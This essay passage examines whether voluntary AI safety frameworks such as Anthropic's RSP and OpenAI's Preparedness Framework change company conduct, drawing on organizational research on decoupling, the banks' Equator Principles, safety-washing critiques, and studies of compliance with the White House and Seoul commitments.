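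The policy also gives those employees a new argument to use in meetings. Before it existed, a researcher who wanted to delay a release had to persuade her manager that the danger was serious. Now, even if she can't convince him of that, she can point out that the company promised to finish a certain test first. He then has to explain why the company should break its word, and he may have to do so in an email that a regulator could later demand to see.

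Outsiders add to the pressure if they can see the gap between the policy and what the company does. A journalist who compares the framework with the latest release can accuse the company of hypocrisy, which embarrasses its leaders and upsets staff who believed the promise. The leaders can respond by complying, and each time they do, the team gains a precedent and perhaps a larger budget. New employees learn the test as a normal part of the job, and after some years few people may remember that the policy was adopted for show.

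The process can fail at any stage. The company may give the job to its public relations staff, or give the safety team no say over releases. Outsiders may never learn about a missed test. Its leaders can also avoid accusations of hypocrisy by withdrawing the promise.

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes how a government agency in a post-communist country came to follow a budgeting method it had adopted for show. The method divided money according to rules, but senior officials kept deciding by their own judgment. To keep up appearances, they hired staff trained to run the formal method. These recruits believed in it, and as they became more numerous and influential, the agency began to budget as its policy described.

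Tilcsik's case study covers only one agency, so it shows that an organization can come to follow standards it adopted for show, but not how often this happens. The setting probably helped, since the country was moving away from communism and the wider political change favored newcomers with modern training. Commercial and political change may work against a safety team at an AI company.

Tilcsik's explanation centers on the people the agency hired. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, give more weight to what organizations say. They argue that a gap between a company's claims about its social and environmental conduct and its actions can stimulate improvement, even if the company never fully lives up to what it said. Most writers on such claims, known as corporate social responsibility (CSR), had treated the gap as a fault to eliminate. Penttilä, in *Aspirational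 Talk in Strategy Texts*, counts goals and ideals that a company cannot yet live up to among its aspirations. If companies could announce only what they already did, their announcements would give nobody a reason to ask for more.

The 2013 article makes a conceptual argument and does not test it. Its authors, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, were more cautious when they returned to the subject in *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021). They used the philosopher John Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and the effect it has on listeners. A company makes a promise when it publishes a safety framework, but whether an engineer spends the next month building safeguards depends on how many other people take up the promise, which the company's spokesperson doesn't control. They warned that scholars who stress that talk is a form of action can give the impression that talk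 is enough. They followed aspirations through exploration, formulation, implementation and evaluation, and treated the link between talk and action as uncertain at every stage.

### Banks and the Equator Principles

The most detailed study of an industry whose public commitments may have improved its conduct is about banks. Large dams, mines and power plants often depend on project finance, which means loans repaid almost entirely from the project's own income. In the early 2000s, campaign groups attacked banks for financing projects that harmed forests and local people. The Rainforest Action Network targeted Citigroup, for example, and Friends of the Earth targeted ABN AMRO. In June 2003, ten banks responded with the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for assessing and managing the social and environmental risks of such projects.

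The standard spread quickly. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, counted 77 members by May 2012 and reported that about 80 percent of cross-border project lending had followed the principles since 2006. A campaigner told them that a bank only had to issue a press release to join. After joining, some banks avoided the rules by inventing lower risk categories or relabeling project loans as general corporate lending. A representative of one member bank recalled that another bank was surprised to learn it had to train its project finance staff about the environment.

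To study how people's accounts of the standard changed, Haack and colleagues conducted 42 interviews with 34 people, including bankers, campaigners and consultants, between 2009 and 2011. They also collected more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010 and coded 3,921 passages by the story each contained about the principles.

In the early documents, the banks mostly talked about how many of them had joined and why it was good for business. Campaigners answered that the standard was a fig leaf and that banks should do what they had signed up to do. From about 2007, the banks increasingly wrote about how they were carrying out the standard, which was what their critics had pressed them on. They described training, internal procedures and public reporting, and some promised to extend the principles to other kinds of lending. The share of positive or neutral articles in the general and trade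 press also rose, from 35 percent in 2004 to 69 percent in 2010.

Banks that had publicly claimed good intentions found it increasingly hard to refuse to act on them, which Haack and colleagues call moral entrapment. Interviewees also compared the principles to a Trojan horse, because the banks had to appoint specialists to apply them, and some of those specialists then pushed for changes elsewhere in the bank, at times with help from outside campaigners. One specialist described carrying the campaigners' demands into the bank. Bankers had first called greater openness about projects impossible, but they came to think they could do it and might even gain from it.

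The study is strong evidence that the banks changed how they talked, but much weaker evidence that they changed how they lent. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of change inside individual banks. Their statistics also cannot show that criticism caused the new language. Many of the banks' statements concerned future plans and left the means unclear, so a skeptic could say that the banks responded to accusations of empty talk only by talking more. The specialists who told the Trojan horse story also had reason to think their own jobs mattered, and the story appeared only twice in all the documents.

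Representatives of banks that had stayed out gave more persuasive testimony, because they had no reason to make the standard look good. They repeatedly said they feared that the principles might "get out of control", which suggests they expected the principles to demand little at first and much more later. This stated fear may also have been a convenient excuse for not joining.

Haack and colleagues thought that easy entry had helped the Equator Principles spread among banks, and that this spread made the standard harder for members to ignore. Stricter entry rules and enforcement might have limited it to a small group of banks. On this view, critics should sometimes tolerate a gap between what an organization says and what it does while it changes. But the study had no stricter standard to compare with the Equator Principles, so this remains a conjecture. Other researchers have tested similar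 claims against pollution data, which record conduct more directly than interviews do.

The banks may also have had a stronger motive to comply than AI companies do. If a campaign stops a half-built dam, the lenders can lose their money because the dam will never earn the income to repay them. AI companies don't depend on a single project in this way, and campaigners have no comparable way to stop a model.

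### When a company keeps the policy and misses its purpose

The agency Tilcsik studied began to do what its policy said. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that an organization can do this and still fail to achieve the policy's purpose. They distinguished the gap between policy and practice from means-ends decoupling, in which staff carry out a policy faithfully but its contribution to the organization's goals is weak or unclear. They argued, from a review of other research rather than a count of cases, that means-ends decoupling becomes more common as outsiders demand more evaluation and reporting, because pretending to follow a policy gets harder while the results of many policies remain difficult to measure.

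A campaign group quoted by Haack and colleagues complained that one Equator bank had agreed to finance 20 projects and declined 66 others, but nobody knew whether any of those decisions had improved conditions for people or the environment. Even a bank that followed every procedure could not have answered the complaint without measuring conditions at the project sites.

Means-ends decoupling is a serious problem for the defenders because the process that gets a policy carried out does nothing to make it effective. Suppose an AI company's framework requires a test of whether a model can answer exam questions about viruses, when the real concern is whether it can help someone in a laboratory. A committed team will make sure the company runs the test before each release, and may resist replacing the test because the team's expertise and influence depend on it. Bromley and Powell warned that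 such policies can divert resources from an organization's main purpose and lead to endless internal reform. Every report would be accurate, but a reader could easily assume that more testing meant more safety.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic says its own framework produced real safeguards. The first RSP set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with protections required once a model reached a certain level of ability. The ASL-3 deployment rules mainly aim to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet them, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the ASL-3 protections for relevant models in May 2025.

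Anthropic had hoped that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would act as an "internal forcing function" by making safeguards a requirement for training and launching models. In February 2026, it judged that this had worked, saying that the RSP had given it an incentive to develop stronger safeguards and that it had put them in place at a reasonable cost. This resembles how a written requirement gives a safety team a claim on money and time, though Anthropic presents the RSP as sincere from the start, not adopted for show.

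Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could have used that doubt to postpone the work, but it says it applied the safeguards as a precaution, which counts against the suspicion that the policy was only for show.

This account comes from Anthropic's own post defending a new version of its policy. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its framework had achieved something, especially since the new version relies on the same forcing effect. The post is more credible because it admits failures, including that the thresholds did little to build agreement about AI's risks. But it does not establish what Anthropic would have done without an RSP. A company that sells a chatbot to the public has good reason to stop it from helping a terrorist, whatever its policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also had frameworks, reported similar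 steps in 2025. Their frameworks could explain those steps, but a shared fear of scandal could explain them equally well. Records showing that Anthropic delayed a launch until the classifiers were ready would help separate these explanations.

Bromley and Powell's distinction raises a separate doubt about whether following a policy achieves its purpose. If Anthropic's account is right, the company closed the gap between policy and practice by building the safeguards its RSP called for. But nobody has measured how much those safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, though they can't show that it is high either. The company supported a longer trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful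 models are available before they finish. A determined attacker might also turn to another developer's model with weaker protections. Blocking dangerous answers still seems likely to help, and in this case it may be the best that one company can do alone.

The problem was harder at the higher safety levels, which Anthropic had left largely undefined. By 2026 it thought some of the protections it had envisaged for them might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its practice consistent with its policy by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the RSP.

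Anthropic published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of ambitious goals that it calls nonbinding and promises to grade itself on in public. The Roadmap is close to what Christensen and colleagues call aspirational talk. Anthropic expects public goals to push its staff the way requirements did. But a researcher who wants to delay a launch has a weaker case if she can cite only a goal, because her manager can agree with the goal and launch anyway.

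### Conditions for turning talk into practice

An organization is more likely to follow a standard it adopted for show when the standard creates work that somebody has to do, and when those who do it have some power over decisions. The banks' specialists had colleagues who saw the principles as a threat to business, and a specialist who can only write reports will usually lose an argument with a colleague who brings in revenue. In an AI company, it matters a great deal whether the safety team can delay a release itself or must ask the product team to do so.

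The wording must also be exact enough for an employee to recognize a breach. If a company skips its safety tests, she can cite a promise like "We will complete these tests before release", but not one like "we take safety seriously". Outsiders need enough information to see the same breach. BankTrack, a network of 36 campaign groups, put pressure on the Equator banks by monitoring their lending year after year. A company whose safeguards are secret will face less of this pressure.

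*Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews at 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without direction from the whole firm, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone intending it. Public shaming may work on leaders who are faking compliance, but a company that is muddling through needs someone inside it with the authority to organize the work.

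Employees also have to be able to say that the company is falling short of its standards. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, describes what happens when managers keep repeating ideals that mainly persuade the managers themselves. Staff compare the ideals with what they see, tension builds, and they eventually disengage. The article proposes that companies shift to agonistic rhetoric, which leaves room for open disagreement. Allowing disagreement also guards against co-optation, because a company that hires people who believe in the standards and then ignores them may improve its image more than its conduct.

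Even when these conditions are met, compliance must not become too burdensome, and the promise has to last long enough for its supporters to gain influence. The banks' language shifted noticeably about four years after they launched the Equator Principles. Anthropic moved faster, activating its ASL-3 protections 20 months after it published the first RSP. But nine months later it replaced much of that policy, before it had to meet the requirements it expected to be hardest.

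## The case that voluntary frameworks are safety-washing and co-optation

Even if Anthropic is right that its framework led it to build real safeguards, critics have other grounds for opposing such frameworks. They say that the frameworks leave companies free to do as they like, that they reassure the public anyway, and that writing and testing them has occupied people who would otherwise have campaigned for limits. One of these criticisms can be true of a framework even if the others are not. For example, a loosely worded framework may not reassure the public if everyone who reads it knows that it is loose.

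### Texts that bind nobody

One way to test the first charge is to ask what each line of a framework would stop anyone from doing. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) did this for the version OpenAI published in April 2025, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

Critics of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compared its coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature, sorted into 24 categories that range from discrimination to the welfare of AI systems. OpenAI prioritized testing whether its models could help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or speed up AI development itself. These abilities cover only parts of three categories. In the weapons category, for instance, the framework doesn't call for tests of whether a model could help build autonomous weapons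 or powerful explosives, and it calls only for research, not tests, on nuclear weapons risks.

Coggins and colleagues then sorted the framework's provisions by how strongly they push someone to act, using a scheme from the study of how objects influence the people who use them. Under this scheme, a notice asking visitors to sign in is a request, because they can walk past it, while a locked turnstile is a demand. The researchers applied it to OpenAI's chief executive (or a person he designates), an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

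Coggins and colleagues found no demands in OpenAI's framework. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, decides how much money and staff the safety work gets, and can reject the group's recommendations or decide without it. The framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, but the text doesn't require it to. Coggins and colleagues add that the board tried and failed to hold the chief executive to account in 2023, the year it dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

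Coggins and colleagues are right to count the framework as a request, but their method nearly guarantees that result. They count it as one partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary norm could demand anything. The result would therefore be the same for a careful framework and a careless one. Their finding about decision-making is more useful, because OpenAI could have given its safety group a veto and chose not to.

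Two of their other claims are weaker. They say that the framework encourages the release of models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm, because OpenAI removed that rating, saying it had played no part in the company's work. But removing the rating permits such releases more than it encourages them. OpenAI had rated its o1 model medium for biological risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, a much weaker capability than being able to help a novice. They also say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helps lead the board's safety committee. They cite an announcement from May 2024, but OpenAI took him off the committee that September.

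Their third headline finding is that the chief executive may release even more dangerous models, especially if a rival does so first. The part about rivals refers to OpenAI's escape clause, whose other conditions are given in an endnote. OpenAI must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep them stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit OpenAI on paper, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

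Siméon Campos, who had been working on European and international AI standards, made a different criticism of the texts in autumn 2023, soon after Anthropic published the first RSP. He compared RSPs with ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in any industry. An organization that follows ISO 31000 decides how much risk it will accept, searches for everything that could go wrong, and estimates how likely and severe each problem would be. It then changes the project until the remaining risk is within the limit, and keeps monitoring and reporting.

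According to Campos, RSPs skipped the first step, which is to set a limit on how likely a catastrophe could be, and limited only what a model could do. A model would reach one proposed threshold if it let most people with a life sciences degree match PhD specialists at developing a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of those graduates could do so. Nobody can answer that without first saying what chance of mass death is tolerable. Anthropic's text also called some dangers "unlikely", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If such a danger came about, the company could say it had been unlucky. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, expects a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year.

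He also objected that RSPs had no systematic way to look for dangers not already on the list, even though the worst nuclear accidents had surprised the people running the plants. And he disliked the escape clause for companies with reckless rivals, which he called the "white knight clause", because every leading developer thinks it has a good reason to be at the front and so could use it.

Campos argued that a lack of data on a new kind of catastrophe shouldn't stop people from estimating its risk, because nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s and got better at estimating with practice. His own attempt shows how rough the first numbers would be. He asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that a model at Anthropic's third safety level would cause human extinction, and some gave figures above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. The sample was informal,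 and we can't tell from later events which estimates were right. Anthropic activated its protections for that level in May 2025, and even if the risk were 5 percent a year, humanity would have had about a 93 percent chance of surviving the next eighteen months.

Because the estimates are so uncertain, a company could choose the experts whose numbers suited it. Campos therefore wanted an independent body to pick a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI specialists. The panel would estimate, for example, how likely particular governments were to steal a model and how likely a stolen model was to help someone build a weapon. It would publish its methods and most of its results.

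Voluntary frameworks can be easy to change even when, as their defenders insisted, the texts are clear. In 2023, Hubinger told a critic that the RSP's conditions for pausing were "very clear", while agreeing that they were insufficient to prevent an AI catastrophe. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI safety work, replied that the condition that mattered had never been in the text. It was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea, since they could rewrite the policy if they didn't. Hubinger answered that he had only said what the conditions were, not that they would never change.

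Voluntary norms are by definition not legally binding, so the first charge is true in that sense. To show that a framework also fails to constrain a company in practice, critics would need a case where the company did something its framework forbade, or rewrote the framework first so that it could. Anthropic's 2026 revision comes close. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that the company's leaders thought their models could well reach the next thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the necessary protections ready by then without pausing or something similar. The best counterexample is Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, which it built when its framework called for them. Lawmakers have given frameworks some legal force since 2023. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to have a framework and follow it, although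 a company that can rewrite its framework can still change much of what it has to follow.

### From ethics washing to safety-washing

The second charge is that people don't know the frameworks are loosely worded, and that companies benefit from the confusion. Loose wording would do less damage if everyone knew about it. Critics of technology companies made the same charge about ethics codes several years before safety frameworks existed.

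Critics adapted the idea of safety-washing from greenwashing, in which a polluting company advertises itself as environmentally friendly. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, discussed "ethics washing" in his 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. He thought that ethics had become the easy option for companies and governments that wanted to avoid regulation, and that companies could pick the ethical principles that suited them. He still saw a role for ethics, and proposed minimum conditions for taking an ethics process seriously, including participation by outsiders, independent oversight, and a statement of how the promises relate to existing law.

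Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, accused the European Union of ethics washing in a 2019 newspaper article. He had served on a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission appointed to write ethical guidelines for AI. He and a colleague were responsible for drafting red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Members friendly to industry objected, and the final text contained no red lines. Metzinger concluded that industry was cultivating ethical debates to delay effective law. But although he did the most to popularize the accusation of ethics washing, he thought these guidelines were better than nothing and described them as the best in the world on the subject.

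Later in 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, described the same strategy in *The Intercept*. He distinguished between voluntary principles with no legal regulation, moderate regulation that asks for technical adjustments, and restrictive regulation that limits or bans a technology. Companies could accept the first two, and in his view they funded academic work on "ethical AI" because it kept attention away from the third. He could describe the funding and the meetings as an insider, but a company's reason for funding an idea doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

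AI safety researchers soon made the same accusation against their own field. Adam Scholl published an online essay, *Safetywashing*, in 2022, before any company had published a safety framework. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues gave the term a measurable meaning. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with a model's general ability, so a company could build a more capable model and report the higher scores as progress on safety.

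Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, took the criticism furthest. He criticized the whole safety agenda of governments and large companies, not the frameworks in particular, and never used the word safety-washing. His example is a woman whose job application an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with her race or gender. Ordinary quality control and red-teaming would miss the problem, because the software has no bug and hasn't been hacked. She can't complain, because she sees only the rejection. To protect her, someone would have to disclose the system's code and training data, the goals its makers gave it, or the reasons for each decision. The safety plans of late 2023 offered little of this, and the American one had companies share their test results with the government, not the public. Deepak P feared that harmful systems would acquire a "veneer" of safety.

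His evidence for an effect on law is thin. He compared the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act with a press release from December 2023 and noticed that "safe" had come to describe the AI more than the people it affects. But a press release isn't a statute, and the final Act bans some of the practices that worried him and Metzinger, including social scoring and predicting crimes from a person's profile alone. His point about the word "safety" is stronger. Coggins and colleagues' list of risks shows how much a document called a safety framework can leave out, including discrimination, privacy and fraud. OpenAI tests its models for some of these problems outside the framework, such as bias and false statements, but a reader who saw only the framework's title might expect it to cover them all.

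Campos criticized the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" for a similar reason. He thought it implied that the company had already decided to keep scaling, whatever its tests showed, and suggested to policymakers that somebody had the danger under control. A diagram used to promote RSPs even marked a "safe region". He wanted companies to call the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and state near the top that they were not a recommendation for public policy. He also wanted each company to point readers to a separate list of measures that it thought would be enough, and promise to adopt them if all its large competitors did the same under reliable enforcement.

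The second charge holds only if somebody believes more than the text supports. A researcher could check this by having officials or customers read a framework and then say what the company must do if a test goes badly. The evidence so far is mostly testimony. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had benefited from letting its senior staff believe this, and that people had relied on such promises. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and that he couldn't remember encountering this himself. He also said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs.

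If Habryka's account is accurate, many of the people with the wrong impression worked at Anthropic or followed it closely, and they had the text, including the clause that allowed the company to change it. Members of the public, who don't read frameworks, might be even easier to mislead, though they may also have paid too little attention for a framework to reassure them.

A framework can also mislead because it is strict. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that, by Anthropic's own account, the company's old policy gave it an incentive not to conclude that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that conclusion would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause. Binding companies more tightly, as some critics want, would strengthen this incentive. As long as companies evaluate their own models, tougher consequences may lead them to publish more reassuring reports. Having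 an outside body decide when a model has crossed a threshold would ease the problem, which is a better argument for outside verification than general distrust of companies.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against taking the accusation too far in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agreed that companies used ethics to improve their image and avoid regulation. But she thought critics who dismissed all talk of ethics as a public relations tool had accepted the companies' view of what ethics is for. Moral philosophy is also a way of examining reasons, and it can expose an empty ethics program as well as make one look good. She was defending moral inquiry, not corporate ethics boards, so her argument doesn't show that any framework is sound.

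Her distinction still applies to the frameworks. It is worth asking how dangerous a model must be before a company should hold it back, even if the company first asked in order to look good. Campos could ask why a threshold mentioned most graduates instead of a tenth of them only because somebody had written the threshold down. If critics treat every framework as washing, they can no longer say that one is worse than another, and a company gains nothing by writing a precise framework instead of a vague one.

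### Who absorbs whom

The third charge is co-optation, in which an organization absorbs new people into its leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The sociologist Philip Selznick described this in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the American South. The agency brought in powerful local interests that could have fought it.

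He described two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, the organization shares the responsibility and the public symbols of authority but keeps the power. The TVA did this with local farmers' associations, whose members helped run its programs but did not decide their purpose. In informal co-optation, the organization gives real influence to a group strong enough to hurt it. The TVA handed much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an association of better-off farmers. These allies protected the agency but also changed it. Its farm program favored richer farmers, and it gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

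Critics of AI frameworks usually mean formal co-optation, in which safety staff improve a company's image but not its conduct. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, as Coggins and colleagues describe it, fits this pattern on paper because the chief executive chooses its members and can act without them. The specialists who entered banks through the Equator Principles and then pushed for changes there would be closer to informal co-optation, if their accounts are accurate. Hiring critics can therefore weaken the opposition or change the company, and the number hired doesn't show which has happened. Better evidence would be which decisions they reversed and how their public statements changed, if at all, after they joined.

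### Did frameworks divert the safety movement?

A group can also lose its strength without joining the company it opposes. Habryka argued that this had happened to the AI safety community during an online discussion of Anthropic's revised RSP in February 2026. He recalled that around 2023, some people wanted to tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and ask for measures to slow it immediately. Others thought it was too early for that and preferred if-then commitments. He said most of the community's resources went into if-then commitments. Some people built organizations such as METR and Apollo Research to design the tests for the "if", and others worked on the "then" inside companies and governments.

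Habryka put the share at around 60 percent of talent and funding. He said the choice had affected where people in AI safety worked more than any other decision, and he considered the effort a huge waste. In his view, the tests never became clear enough to trigger anything, and the few companies that made something like an if-then commitment came to regret it.

Other participants disputed the share. One pointed out that many researchers were working on techniques to prevent or understand dangerous behavior in models, which has little to do with company promises. The same person said METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier. Another argued that tests of dangerous abilities were popular before anyone proposed if-then commitments, that they have other uses, and that most people in AI safety work on neither. A third thought the UK's AI Security Institute was much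 larger than either METR or Apollo.

Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, replied that she believed only two or three of its current employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. A commenter then named 14 METR staff, including Barnes, who had been around the AI safety community for years. Barnes replied that many of them had been students, grantmakers or policy staff, not full-time technical researchers. Habryka said technical researchers were the wrong group to count, because he thought the movement had a greater shortage of organizers and communicators. He agreed, however, that Anthropic and OpenAI had each taken more people than METR had.

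How many people the frameworks drew away from direct advocacy depends on what those people would have done otherwise, so a headcount can't settle the argument. Suppose 600 people worked on the frameworks. If 450 of them would otherwise have done technical research or taken ordinary jobs at AI companies, the frameworks drew 150 people away from direct advocacy, not 600. Grant records and interviews about job decisions could narrow the estimate, though people who now regret a choice may misremember their alternatives.

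Whether direct advocacy would have worked also matters. A defender of RSPs replied to Habryka that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of many people's hopes, and that this counted even more heavily against the campaign for an immediate pause. Habryka answered that he had never meant a sudden pause, but liability for harm, taxes on AI chips, limits on new data centers, and telling lawmakers plainly that AI could kill everyone. He saw signs that politicians would consider such measures in California's SB 1047, a bill on liability for AI disasters, and in calls by Senator Bernie Sanders and others in Congress for a moratorium on data centers.

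These examples only partly support Habryka's argument. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols, so it borrowed from the frameworks as well as competing with them. Habryka also named the EU's AI Act as direct regulation, but another participant observed that the code of practice for complying with it relies on the methods of RSPs. Other evidence bears on whether the frameworks made such laws easier or harder to pass.

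METR doesn't fit Selznick's definition well, whatever its share of the field's talent. It is an independent nonprofit, and Habryka himself welcomed that its staff had begun to call openly for regulation, which co-opted critics would be unlikely to do. Barnes said its purpose was to find out how dangerous AI systems are, so that the world isn't taken by surprise, and to give people neutral advice. She acknowledged that she might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past. Diverted effort would be a loss, but a movement can choose its priorities badly without being co-opted. Co-optation is more plausible for researchers who joined the companies and depend on them for salaries, shares and access to models.

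Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, argued that people once expected alarming test results to shock lawmakers into acting, but that no scientific finding can replace advocacy. Jim Babcock replied that experts also need the tests to understand what is happening. Both can be right, since campaigners for a law will have to say which abilities make a model dangerous, but knowing this won't be enough to get the law passed.

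### Critics who would keep the frameworks

People who make these charges want different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, is among those who reject the frameworks outright. After the 2026 revision, he wrote that he had never believed in Anthropic's policy at all and had been right to call it "empty". A reader of Mowshowitz's essay searched for a written prediction and couldn't find one, though another recalled hearing Yudkowsky make such predictions at an event in 2024. The first reader also objected to the word "empty", comparing the policy to a vegan diet, which he called grossly insufficient to end animal suffering but not empty.

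Campos criticized RSPs harshly and expected them to do harm by default, but he wanted to keep much of their content. He valued their tests, safety margins and detailed lists of protections, and thought these belonged inside a proper risk management system. Much of his objection was to the claims companies made for their RSPs. The Center for AI Safety likewise accepted RSPs as one layer of defense but denied that they deserved most of the movement's effort. For critics like these, a stopgap can be worth having if it is honestly labeled.

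Anthropic's revised policy partly fits that label. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do, much like the separate list Campos asked for in 2023. Mowshowitz approved of the honesty, since he thought it was better to drop a promise openly than to break it silently. But he wanted Anthropic to say it was "intending" to do things, rather than "committed" to them, when it could change them at will. He also regretted the loss of the old promises, because he thought even soft commitments had been good for safety when the company treated breaking them as a serious matter.

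More honest labels would answer much of the second charge but strengthen the first, because a document that states only intentions commits the company to even less.

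## What AI companies did with their commitments

Companies have had more than three years to act on their promises. Researchers have mostly graded what companies publish about themselves, since outsiders can see little else. The promises faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, when alarming evaluation results and accidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to make decisions that lost them time and money.

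### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied from a phrase in the text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a program to detect threats from insiders, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. It earned no point if the documents gave too little detail or the researchers found none. They left out leaks and press reports, so each company could influence its score by deciding what to publish.

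Two researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The pledge's vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For instance, one commitment is to protect children, but the pledge doesn't specify from what or how.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the gap reflects which companies were willing to sign first, and we can learn very little from it about the effect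 of signing.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23 percent, because one of its tables shows full marks for Palantir, while the text lists it among the zeros.) A zero is hard to interpret, because describing defenses in detail may help a thief and some signatories hardly develop models at all. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three indicators, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security without helping a thief much.

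Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies averaged 34 percent on that commitment, and eight scored zero. A reward attracts reports only if people know about it, so a company that doesn't advertise one probably offers little or none. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for an existing reward program but didn't say that the program covered its AI systems, and the researchers gave it no point.

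High scores can mislead too. Fourteen of the 16 companies got the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, but eight of the 16 made no models that produce either, so most of those eight kept the promise without doing anything. All 16 reported what their models could do, which a company has to do anyway to sell them. The researchers also gave credit for steps toward a commitment without subtracting for steps away from it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

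The scores therefore measure disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to disclose anything to the public. A company with a low score might have kept most of its promises without disclosing that it had. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. Its automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed, so a company could have earned points for things it did before signing.

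### Who kept the Seoul promise

The central promise made at Seoul is easier to check, because it required each company to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Of the 16 companies that signed at the summit itself, ten had published a framework for severe risks.

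*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that failed to publish, including all three from China. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard when the deadline passed and concluded that most of the original 16 had not kept every part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral.

The 12 frameworks are still some of the best evidence that a voluntary pledge changed what companies did. Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half of them appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline. xAI's first version dates from the month of the summit in France. The pledge probably helps explain why so many companies finished these documents at about the same time, but lawmakers had also begun to ask for them. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers and California's SB 53 both require them,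 so companies may have been preparing for the law as much as honoring the pledge.

Eight of the 20 companies that promised to write a framework hadn't done so, even though writing one is a small burden compared with delaying a model.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

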